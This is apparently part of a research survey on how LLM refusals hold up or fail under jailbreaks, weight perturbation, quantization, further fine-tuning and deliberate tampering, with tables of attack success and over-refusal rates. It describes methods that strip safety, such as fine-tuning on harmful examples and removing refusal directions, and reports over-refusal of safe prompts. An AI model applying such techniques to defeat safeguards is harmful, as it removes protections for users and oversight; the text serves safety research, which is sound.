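A disguised request can look innocent even when the answer to it would look harmful. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models to briefly summarize their intended answer, check it against a safety policy, and only then reply. They call this method Answer-Then-Check, and users see only the final reply.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on StrongREJECT requests, as judged by HarmBench's classifier. The ordinary SFT model learned from a larger dataset that did not include the draft and check.

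| Test | Original | Ordinary SFT | Answer-Then-Check, SFT | Answer-Then-Check, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Prompts rewritten against this model | 41.9% | 31.0% | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| Varied jailbreak templates | 79.9% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| Requests nested in other tasks | 24.0% | 12.1% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Requests nested in fiction | 22.4% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
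| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 6.4% | 5.2% | 2.8% | 0.8% |

Ordinary SFT was already enough against templates and fiction. The draft and check helped most against reworded requests, as expected from the rationale for them, and over-refusal also fell. The exact attack success rates depend on the judge. With Llama Guard, another safety classifier, about 30% of the reworded requests counted as successful against the SFT version, three times HarmBench's figure.

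Cao and colleagues also built their own version of deliberative alignment. Measured with Llama Guard, it failed 15.3% and 4.5% of the time on two kinds of attack, compared with 10.2% and 3.2% for Answer-Then-Check with SFT. Both refused 2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts. Drafting an answer first gave a modest advantage over reasoning about the request alone, at least in this reimplementation.

Reinforcement learning rewarded safe drafts as well as safe replies, and the drafts became safe under several attacks. This reduces the risk of leaking harmful text, but also means the model often avoids the harm before it reaches the check. Part of the decision has apparently moved back toward the start of the output. A test that starts from a harmful draft would show whether the check still works.

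### Correcting the reasoning and the answer separately

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, first tested whether ordinary refusals use reasoning. In several chat models, they disabled the attention heads in the first 11 layers that were most informative about correct reasoning. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 41.4% to 23.8%, while its safety rate barely changed (100% to 99.6%). This shows that refusing blunt requests doesn't need those heads, but it is weak evidence about disguised requests, where reasoning would matter more.

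They then trained base models on explained answers, much like the reasoning-augmented SFT in section 6, and examined the remaining failures. In about 15% of them, the reasoning and the answer disagreed, with one safe and the other harmful. To correct such cases, their method computes one DPO loss for the reasoning and one for the answer:

$$L = w_{r}L_{r} + w_{a}L_{a}.$$

The weights for each pair of responses depend on how much the harmfulness of each part differs between the two. If nearly all of the difference is in the answers, training concentrates on the answer.

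The table shows attack success on SorryBench, a set of harmful requests with several kinds of rewording. DPO here follows ordinary SFT and involves no reasoning.

| Model and training | Plain | Changed style | Persuasion | Encoded | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, SFT | 43.9% | 31.9% | 9.7% | 2.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, SFT with reasoning | 14.1% | 11.3% | 7.6% | 0.1% | 7.8% |
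| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 6.6% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 26.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, weighted DPO | 8.4% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 16.8% | 13.9% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT with reasoning | 10.2% | 5.8% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 2.5% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, weighted DPO | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

On Llama-2-7B, DPO alone still failed on a quarter of requests in other languages, and adding reasoning clearly helped. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO without reasoning did almost as well as the full method, and the weighting added little. Standard DPO on the same reasoned data had an average attack success rate of 1.8%, compared with 0.8% for the weighted version. Most of that gap came from encoded requests, on which standard DPO's results varied widely. Hu and colleagues measured general knowledge but not over-refusal, so some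 of these low rates may reflect a more cautious model.

### Does reasoning remove the abrupt failure or move it?

If reasoning models usually failed through the refusal cliff, many failures should combine safe reasoning with a harmful answer. Hu and colleagues found that at most 15% of failures did. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because a model can write harmful reasoning while its activations still indicate harm, and the models learned to reason from different data. But together they make it unlikely that one weak point at the end of the reasoning explains most failures in every model.

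Training for general reasoning doesn't provide that protection either. Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, gave harmful answers to 75.0% of SorryBench's plain requests in Hu and colleagues' tests, though Yin and colleagues count the Phi family among the well-aligned models with little or no cliff. SorryBench includes milder requests, such as those for unqualified advice, which may account for some of the difference. Still, a model can be unsafe even if its refusal score doesn't drop sharply at the end of its reasoning.

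Safety training can also protect a model when the reasoning is missing. When Hu and colleagues made their trained Llama-3.2-3B skip its reasoning, average attack success rose only from 0.6% to 0.8%. The TARS model likewise kept most of its resistance when attacks broke its format. However, *Strong but Brittle* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning-based safeguards can fail almost completely under some simple attacks, and that more reasoning effort did not help against them.

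In some models, reasoning therefore seems to move the abrupt failure from the first words of the output to the transition between reasoning and answer. Training aimed at safe reasoning can lower attack success substantially, but none of these experiments shows that it makes attack success rise more gradually as attacks get stronger, because they mostly compare kinds of attack at one strength each. A suitable test would strengthen one attack in small steps and record, for every request, whether the reasoning favored refusal and whether the answer was harmful. The weakness would lie in the model's judgment of the request if the reasoning changed first, and in the transition if the answers changed while the reasoning still favored refusal.

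## Changing weights and activations directly: where refusal holds and where it fails

Anyone with a model's weights can measure a full degradation curve by changing the weights by increasing amounts and making the same harmful requests after each change.

### A flat region with a sharp edge

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, drew such curves for four open assistants from the Llama, Mistral and Vicuna families. They drew a random number for every weight, which gives a random direction d in the space of all possible weights. They then rescaled d in each layer i to the size of that layer's own weights θ_i:

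$$\hat{d}_i = \frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}\,\|\theta_i\|.$$

The altered model has weights θ + αd̂, where θ is the original weights and d̂ is a direction scaled to match the magnitude of each layer's weights. Setting α = 0.1 therefore changes each layer's weights by a tenth of their magnitude. At each value of α, the model responded to 80 openly harmful requests, and the attack success rate was the share of responses that contained no refusal phrase.

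The one-dimensional plots show the attack success rate for α between −0.5 and 0.5, where negative values move the weights the opposite way. The two-dimensional plots add a second random direction and show attack success as height. Both kinds show a flat area around the original model, where the altered models refuse about as well as it does, and then an abrupt rise. Peng and colleagues call the flat area the safety basin. They found it in all four models, and again with a second set of requests and with a safety classifier as the judge. Neighboring points were about 0.05 apart, so the plots can't show how steep the rise is at a finer scale.

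The basin applies only to direct requests. Peng and colleagues also tested jailbreak prompts that worked on the original model, and found that small random changes to the weights often made them fail. Only four such prompts worked on Llama-2, but Vicuna showed the same sensitivity.

### What the VISAGE score measures

To compare models, the paper reduces each curve to a score called VISAGE:

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\left[100 - S(\alpha)\right], \quad \text{counting only points where } S(\alpha) < 100.$$

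S(α) is the attack success rate in percent, and the average covers α from −0.5 to 0.5 and three random directions. A higher score is meant to indicate a safer neighborhood. The three models below are invented, and each has five points.

| Invented model | S at α = −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5 | VISAGE | Average margin over all five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide basin, sharp edge | 100, 0, 0, 0, 100 | 100 | 60 |
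| Narrow basin, sharp edge | 100, 100, 0, 100, 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Gradual slope | 90, 20, 0, 20, 90 | 56 | 56 |

For the sloping model, the margins are 10, 80, 100, 80 and 10, which average 56. For the other two, the formula drops every point at 100% and keeps only margins of 100, so a wide basin and a narrow one get the same score. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as something like an average depth and leave measuring width to future work. A high VISAGE score is therefore weak evidence that a basin is wide, and it doesn't show whether the edge is sharp.

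### Could training explain the differences between models?

The published ranking puts Llama-3-8B first, then Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. It mostly uses each model's default system prompt, and these prompts differ in how much safety content they include.

| Model | Default prompt | No prompt | Llama-2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none exists | 81.1 | 90.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 85.3 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
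| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 82.0 | 64.9 | 73.7 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 77.4 | 73.6 | 81.6 |

Mistral drops below Vicuna when every model has the same prompt or none. An older version of Mistral fell from 74.1 to 20.8 when its prompt was removed, a larger change than the difference between any two models in the table.

Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna v1.5 are the most useful pair because both started from Llama-2-7B. Meta used SFT followed by RLHF, while Vicuna's developers used SFT on shared ChatGPT conversations. Llama-2-7B-Chat scores 7.1 points higher without a prompt and 3.7 points higher with Llama-2's prompt. RLHF could have caused this, but so could the safety data that Meta added. Vicuna's score with its default prompt is also 77.37 in one of the paper's tables and 73.26 in another, so the gap between the models is not much larger than the measurement error. The remaining comparisons involve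 different base models. Model size matters too, as the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 assistant had a wider basin than the 7-billion one.

Comparing a model with its own earlier version avoids most of these problems. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two newer assistants on 3,000 randomly chosen examples of harmless instructions. VISAGE fell from 78.5 to 57.0 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 67.7 to 52.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. The attack success rate of the fine-tuned models themselves rose by less, from 2.1% to 12.7% and from 3.2% to 9.8%. An ordinary safety test would therefore have missed part of the damage, because the models still refused most requests but could tolerate less further change. (The two models' scores shouldn't be compared with each other, since Bach and colleagues set the range of α separately for each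 model.)

### Long in one direction, narrow in others

Peng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can bring Llama-2's attack success rate to 90%. This is consistent with a wide basin because a random change to the weights hardly moves a model in any particular direction. In a space of n dimensions, a random step of length L typically moves only about L/√n along any one chosen line. With 7 billion weights, √n is about 84,000. If moving one unit along some harmful direction destroyed refusal, a random step would have to be roughly 84,000 units long to move that far along it. Fine-tuning computes its direction from the training data, so it can move that far with a much shorter step.

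Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, measured how far a model's weights could move in different directions before safety fell below a threshold. They defined an alignment direction as the assistant's weights minus the base model's, and obtained harmful directions by fine-tuning on harmful examples.

| Model | Tolerated distance, alignment direction | Tolerated distance, harmful direction | Ratio |
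|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They call this shape a narrow safety basin and conclude that changes at right angles to the alignment direction rapidly compromise safety. That conclusion is too broad, because almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the alignment direction, and Peng and colleagues found that models tolerate random changes well. The basin is narrow along the directions that harmful training takes, which are a small subset. The long axis may also be less impressive than it looks, because the measure records the largest tolerated distance without separating movement toward the base model from movement away from it.

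Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, turned the same gap into a theorem. Suppose a model still gives safe answers with probability p, on average, after random noise of standard deviation σ has been added to every weight. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a distance ‖Δ‖ in any direction, the noisy model's safety is at least

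$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\Delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B on one safety benchmark, they established σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9. The guarantee then falls to 50% once fine-tuning has moved the weights by about 0.0038. But noise of that size in 7 billion weights adds up to a total movement of about 250, some 65,000 times as far. The guarantee holds for any fine-tuning, but only over distances that are tiny compared with the random changes the model withstands.

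### Does the edge belong to safety or to the whole model?

Peng and colleagues argue that the basin is specific to safety. When they moved Llama-2-7B-Chat's weights along a random direction, its scores on three subjects from the MMLU knowledge test changed gradually, and its text stayed fluent until |α| passed about 0.4. Their sample answers show that either refusal or arithmetic can fail first. The model solved an arithmetic problem but complied with a harmful request at α = −0.25, while at α = 0.25 it refused the request but could no longer do the arithmetic.

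Chen and colleagues found the opposite in newer models. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral, general knowledge, mathematics and coding also had basins, so a sharp edge is not unique to safety. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as wide as the one for general knowledge, and coding failed earlier than general knowledge. In Mistral, the safety basin was clearly narrower than the one for general knowledge.

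The choice of test may explain part of the disagreement. A model can score 25% on MMLU by guessing, so a weak model's score has little room to fall. Phrase matching counts gibberish as a successful attack, so a model that breaks down completely will always appear to have lost its safety as well.

The basin's edge also depends on pass-or-fail scoring. Chen and colleagues got smooth curves when they used likelihoods, much as Anil and colleagues did with many-shot prompts. Chen's group argues that the basin is more than a threshold effect, because answers inside it are often worded differently but still correct. This shows that the models' success doesn't depend on exact wording, but a correct answer could still become steadily less likely without changing the score. Model size also matters, since a Qwen model with half a billion parameters showed a smooth slope where larger models had basins.

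Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful data for ten steps, then measured its safety and general abilities along the direction in which the weights had moved. Safety collapsed quickly while knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed intact, whereas random weight changes can damage safety and general ability together.

### Turning refusal up in steps

Steering changes activations instead of weights, and in section 6 it mostly changed attack success gradually. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B toward refusal along their 11 directions, scaled to equal length, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The table shows the share of harmless prompts refused at each strength for five of these directions.

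| Source of the direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for unqualified advice | 29% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Help with crimes | 22% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| General safety | 25% | 59% | 99% | 100% |
| Tasks the model can't perform | 22% | 38% | 69% | 96% |
| Incomplete questions | 20% | 38% | 47% | 88% |

As strength increases, refusals rise steeply for the directions related to safety or policy and more slowly for the others, with no flat region followed by a step. Refusals of harmful prompts rise much less because they had already reached 89% to 97% at strength 10.

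Some of the difference may come from how the judge counted refusals. Steering along the incomplete-questions direction tends to produce short expressions of confusion, which a refusal classifier may not always recognize as refusals. The Llama-3-8B measurements also don't show whether refusal rose gradually or abruptly, because the researchers reported no strengths between 1 and 2.5. At strength 1, the model refused 30% to 34% of harmless prompts whichever direction they used. At 2.5, it refused 98% to 100% with the safety-related directions and 70% to 93% with the others.

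None of these curves shows how refusals fail, because a model that responds smoothly to this push could still lose its refusals suddenly when someone pushes the other way.

### Compression as an everyday test

Companies and users often store a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, without meaning to affect refusal. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested six levels of this compression on the KV caches of nine models. The KV cache holds values that a model has already computed for earlier tokens, so compressing it changes activations but not weights. Refusal failed at 6 bits in a Qwen model and began to fail at 4 in Mistral-7B, but it held until 2 in Llama and Gemma. In Mixtral-8x7B, refusal weakened gradually before it collapsed at 2 bits.

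These failures look sudden partly because bits are a coarse scale. Going from 4 bits to 2 cuts the number of available values from 16 to 4 and makes the gaps between them about five times as wide. At 6 bits, Qwen's score on a test of following instructions also fell from 69.5% to 16.8%, which suggests that the damage was general rather than limited to refusal.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compressed the weights of three small models and found much smaller effects, with no consistent relation to the number of bits. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful answers rose from 18.0% to 24.2% at 4.5 bits per weight but did not rise at 4.25 bits in another format. On jailbreak prompts without a prefill, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance rate fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. It also refused more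 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Neither rate changed significantly in any of the 8-bit versions.

To test whether any change of the same size would have this effect, Kaya took the two models whose rates had shifted and replaced their rounding errors with shuffled or random ones. Across six versions of each model, the rates moved in both directions, and the average change was close to zero. Kaya then multiplied the real errors by factors from −1 to 2, and compliance changed almost linearly with the factor. With the errors at half their real size, Llama complied 5.8 percentage points less often, although its predictions of ordinary text had barely changed.

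The two experiments started from different refusal rates, which may explain why one found a flat basin and the other a straight line. Peng and colleagues used blunt requests that the original models almost always refused. A model can move much closer to complying with such requests before any answer changes, so the plot stays flat. Kaya's models already complied with 18% or 45% of requests, so many of the other requests were probably close to the boundary, where a small change in the weights can alter the answer. Testing a compressed or edited model only on requests that the original refuses easily could therefore miss a gradual loss of safety until the model is close to complying.

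## Further fine-tuning: slow erosion, sudden loss and the choice of objective

Refusals survive fairly large random changes to a model's weights, but much smaller changes in a direction set by fine-tuning can destroy them (see the safety basin in section 10). Fine-tuning is also the most common change made to assistants in practice, because companies adapt them to their own tasks. It involves two training methods (section 1), the one that taught the model to refuse and the one that adapts it afterwards, and most experiments vary only the second.

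### Six ways to teach the same task

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned finished assistants on harmless material covering school mathematics, engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity advice. They compared six training objectives, keeping the learning rate, adapters and number of training tokens the same. The objectives included SFT, DPO, ORPO and ordinary training with an added KL penalty.

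Conditional fine-tuning puts a control token, such as one for "safe" or "unsafe", before each prompt, so that the model ties its behavior to the token. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for some bad behavior, such as fallacious reasoning, to half of the training prompts. This is meant to make the model connect the bad behavior with the request and not show it when it isn't asked to.

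The researchers then tried five stock jailbreak prompts on each model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on mathematics, attack success rates were similar across objectives after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens and diverged at 200,000 to 400,000. They rose most steeply with SFT and DPO and ended lowest with ORPO. At 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems, while the inoculated model had a rate of 9.3% and solved 73.5%. Inoculation looks like the better choice, since the 0.6-point difference in attack success means little.

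The averages over all attacks and training budgets are less tidy. The table gives them in percent, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |
| KL penalty | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |
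| Conditional | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.8 |
| Inoculation | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |

Outside mathematics, all the intervals overlap. In mathematics, SFT has the second-lowest average and the KL penalty the highest, and their intervals don't overlap. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which groups the KL penalty with ORPO as objectives that substantially reduce vulnerability. Averaging over budgets weights small and large budgets equally, so it can hide a difference that appears only at large budgets. But the KL penalty's average can be higher than SFT's only if the KL models did worse at some budgets or under some attacks.

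The KL formula in the paper also has a minus sign that would reward the model for drifting from its reference. This is probably a misprint, because the KL models barely changed on a separate test of personality traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. SFT and inoculation both shifted those traits at large budgets, so where inoculation helped, it protected only refusals.

DPO and ORPO also used information that the other objectives didn't, because the researchers included unsafe answers among the rejected ones. This amounts to some extra safety training. Safety still eroded about as fast under DPO as under SFT, so the unsafe examples can't be the whole reason for ORPO's result. They may help only in combination with ORPO's SFT term.

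All of these models had already been through their developers' safety training, so the experiment does not show whether refusals trained with ORPO last longer than those trained with SFT.

### Refusals added by DPO, then worn down

Guan, Chen and Pan (September 2026) came closer to addressing that question in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, because they varied the safeguard and kept the later training fixed. They strengthened refusals in three finished assistants from the Qwen and Llama families, either with DPO on safety pairs or by steering activations, and then fine-tuned the models on the harmless Alpaca instructions. Two simple kinds of steering hardly changed anything, so the table omits them. The third, flow-based steering, did better.

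| Safeguard | Role-play jailbreak, before → after | Prompt that rules out refusal phrases, before → after | Harmless prompts refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 41.1% → 73.5% | 28.8% → 39.4% | 20.5% → 16.9% |
| DPO | 2.7% → 43.6% | 1.7% → 14.9% | 27.7% → 17.5% |
| Flow-based steering | 30.8% → 60.2% | 19.8% → 35.8% | 28.1% → 30.8% |

DPO had the lowest attack success rate both before and after fine-tuning. But its rate also rose the most, by an average of 27.1 percentage points across the two attacks, compared with 22.7 for flow-based steering and 21.5 with no added safeguard.

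Whether DPO's protection was less durable depends on the scale used to measure it. Under the role-play jailbreak, the DPO model was 38.4 percentage points safer than the untreated model before fine-tuning and 29.9 points safer afterwards, so it kept more than three quarters of its lead. Its loss looks much worse when measured by the odds of a successful attack, which rose about 28-fold for the DPO model and only 4-fold for the untreated model. The two scales differ because the DPO model's attack success rate started near zero, where the same rise in percentage points multiplies the odds by much more than it would in the middle of the range.

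The comparison with steering is also uneven, because later training can overwrite the protection DPO stores in the weights, whereas Guan and colleagues reapplied the steering each time a fine-tuned model ran. Fine-tuning could therefore weaken the steering's effect but not erase it. They measured only before and after fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether either safeguard failed gradually.

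The activations of the fine-tuned DPO models still contained usable signs of harm. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, blocking answers that a probe flagged cut the average jailbreak success rate from 50.0% to 4.2% and slightly increased over-refusal. This agrees with the finding in section 2 that recognition of harm outlasts refusal under fine-tuning.

### How a harmless update can bend toward refusal

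It isn't obvious why training on mathematics should affect refusals at all. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from the reason to expect that it wouldn't. Suppose safety depends mainly on a few directions in the space of weights. Near the original weights, a change Δθ then lowers the model's average log probability of giving its original safe answers by about

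$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta.$$

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predictions on safety examples respond to movement in each direction. A random step hardly moves a model along any particular direction (section 10), so it should do almost no damage.

Their answer is that a training run doesn't follow a straight line. A toy example with two weights shows why. Let x be a weight that the new task depends on and y one that refusals depend on, and let the task's loss be −x − cxy, with c positive. Training starts at x = y = 0, where only x affects the loss, so the first step changes only x. Once x has grown, raising y also lowers the loss, and y starts to grow at rate cx. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2. If moving y raises the loss on refusals by ½λy², the damage is about λc²t⁴/8, which grows with the fourth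 power of training time even though the first step was harmless.

In the general case, with g the gradient of the new task's loss at the start, the weights follow

$$\theta(t)-\theta^{*} = -t\,g + \frac{t^{2}}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^{3}).$$

The first term is the initial direction, which may avoid the sensitive directions almost completely, and the second is the bend. Springer and colleagues prove that the fourth-power law follows if three conditions hold: safety is concentrated in a few sharp directions, the initial gradient nearly avoids them, and the bend points into them with at least a minimum strength. If the initial gradient doesn't avoid them, the damage begins at once and grows with the square of time.

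The next table shows why smooth growth of this kind can look sudden. It uses a hypothetical model that refuses with a single word, at first with near certainty, and assumes that the word's log probability has fallen by 3 at step 100 in both cases.

| Training step | Failures if loss grows as t² | Failures if loss grows as t⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0% | 0.03% |
| 25 | 17.1% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 52.8% | 17.1% |
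| 75 | 81.5% | 61.3% |
| 100 | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Someone who tested the fourth-power model at steps 10 and 25 would probably call it safe. Its failure rate rises from 10% to 90% while training time grows 2.2-fold, compared with 4.7-fold under the square law.

The table extrapolates the law beyond what the theorem proves. The theorem covers only the early part of training, and it gives a lower limit on the damage, so refusals may fail faster. It also assumes idealized continuous training from a model whose safety behavior is already optimal, though the paper includes a version with weaker assumptions. The paper calls the damage "structurally inevitable", but this applies only where the three conditions hold, and nobody has measured the third on a real language model. Springer and colleagues say that measuring it would take too much computation.

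Their experiments test other parts of the account. They approximated the Fisher matrices of two small models from 100 safe answers, and the matrices did concentrate in a few directions. They also scored how far each fine-tuned model had moved along these sensitive directions. Under full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated damaging datasets from benign ones, but it missed one set of 100 harmless-looking instructions that did a lot of damage. With low-rank adapters, it didn't clearly track harm. The score measures only the total movement after training, so it can't show whether the path was straight or bent.

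The starting model also mattered. Full fine-tuning on the same 100 mathematics problems raised the average harmfulness of answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.24 to 3.42 for Qwen3-1.7B but only from 1.11 to 1.38 for Llama-3.2-3B.

### Measured curves don't show a slow start

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tracked the internal changes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as fine-tuning on ten harmful examples weakened its refusals. They identified a small set of directions that control refusal in the original model. At each checkpoint, they measured how closely the activations on harmful prompts aligned with those directions, how far the directions had rotated, and what share of each training update fell along them.

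| Step | Alignment with original refusal directions | Rotation of the directions | Share of update along them | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 700 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41% |

The share of the update along refusal directions grows, as expected under the geometric account, in which training turns toward those directions as it proceeds. But the first measured share is already 0.12, and attack success rises in nearly a straight line. Under a pure fourth-power law, only about a quarter of the total damage would have happened by step 700, but in this run it was closer to two thirds. This result doesn't refute the law, which sets only a minimum, but it suggests that some of the damage was direct from the start, which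 is unsurprising when the training examples are themselves harmful.

These measurements appear to come from a method that freezes the model's weights and learns small edits to its activations. When Asif and Mohammadi Amiri instead trained low-rank adapters on ten harmful examples, attack success on the same model reached 69% to 75%. So the gradual change was partly due to their fine-tuning method.

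Some experiments show much steeper curves. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to refuse and then fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful answers rose from about 21% to over 70% in five steps, and to about 80% by step 20. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless data, most of the damage to safety also came in the first ten steps, and a gentler start to training prevented much of it (section 2). In all these cases the damage comes early and then slows down, rather than building up unseen before a collapse. The loss looks sudden because a few steps at a normal learning rate change the model a lot. Ten steps in one experiment can change a model more than a thousand steps do in another, so the number of steps is a poor way to compare experiments.

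Fine-tuning on the same harmless data can also give very different results. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri trained adapters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and attack success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose to between 34% and 39%. Vennemeyer and colleagues also trained adapters for this model on GSM8K, but their average attack success with SFT was 8.5%. The two teams used different attacks and training settings, but the gap is several times larger than any difference between the six objectives. A company that wants to protect refusals should probably look at its learning rate and amount of training before its choice of objective.

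RefusalGuard itself is a penalty that a developer adds during fine-tuning:

$$L = L_{task} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|P_{ref}(\tilde{h}-h)\|^2\right].$$

Here h is an activation before the learned edit, h̃ is the same activation after it, and P_ref keeps only the part of the change along the refusal directions. The model can still learn in all other directions. After training on the ten harmful examples, attack success fell smoothly as the penalty grew, from 41% with λ = 0 to 12% with λ = 0.1 and 7% with λ = 0.5. Average performance on useful tasks dropped from 78.1% to 74.9%. After training on GSM8K, the protected Llama model had attack success rates of 3.5% to 5.0%, and its accuracy was 1.7 points below that of the adapter-trained model. Circuit breakers were less effective after the ten harmful examples, with attack success rates of 21.5% to 27.0%, but still far better than no protection.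 Like Qi and colleagues' restraint on the first few tokens, the penalty helps only when whoever fine-tunes the model wants to keep the refusals.

### Safety data that resembles the later task

Unusually, Hsiung and colleagues varied how the models learned to refuse. They trained base models to follow instructions and mixed different sets of safety examples into that training. For each later task, they selected 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, either at random or because their internal representations were the most or least similar to those of the task's data. They then fine-tuned the models on the task. They hypothesized that similar data uses the same internal pathways, so later training overwrites the refusals more directly.

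The table shows the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, with 5,000 safety examples in the first three rows.

| Safety data | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the later task | 39.0% | 80.3% |
| Random | 36.7% | 76.3% |
| Least similar | 35.7% | 70.0% |
| All 7,774 examples | 29.7% | 53.3% |

Across two model sizes, two amounts of safety data and four later tasks, the least similar data gave the safer model in 15 of 16 comparisons. The exception was Llama-2-7B with 5,000 safety examples, fine-tuned on harmful answers. So the effect seems real, but it is usually a few percentage points. Some of it may have existed before the later training, when the 13-billion-parameter models gave harmful answers to an average of 16.7% of requests with similar data and 10.3% with dissimilar data.

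The amount of safety data mattered more. The complete set, which includes all the similar examples, beat the least similar 5,000 in seven of eight comparisons, so a developer would be unwise to discard safety examples just because they resemble a customer's data. More practically, Hsiung and colleagues suggest choosing, from several available models, the one whose safety data is least like the task at hand. They also recommend keeping safety data private so that attackers can't imitate it.

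Similarity made little difference to how abruptly refusals failed. In the five-step collapse described above, where each model had 1,000 safety examples, the rate of harmful answers at step five was 73.3% with similar data and 70.3% with dissimilar data.

### Deliberate tampering

Someone who wants to remove refusals can try many settings and keep the one that works best. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models this way against nine kinds of tampering, ranging from ordinary fine-tuning to direct interference with internal representations. It ran 40 trials for each combination of model and attack. To exclude models that had merely broken down, it counted only trials that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by at most 10%.

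For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. This is an average score, not an attack success rate. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defenses, including circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and the triplet-based training from section 7. The most harmful attack was usually fine-tuning on examples that pair harmful answers with a jailbreak-style prompt.

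The benchmark offers little support for a general rule about post-training. Base models and their post-trained versions may differ in tamper resistance, but the difference ran in opposite directions in the Llama-3 and Qwen3 families. Hossain and colleagues report only the worst result for each attack, so their figures show the end of a degradation curve but not the path to it. They also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that defenses advertised as surviving thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning survived only several hundred when outsiders tested them.

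Some defenses specifically target harmful fine-tuning. TAR simulates it during safety training and teaches the model to keep preferring refusals afterwards. SEAM arranges the weights so that training on harmful answers also damages the model's general abilities, which would leave the attacker with a useless model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tests both against an attack that uses no fine-tuning and instead removes refusal directions like those in section 1. The table gives success rates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after the removal.

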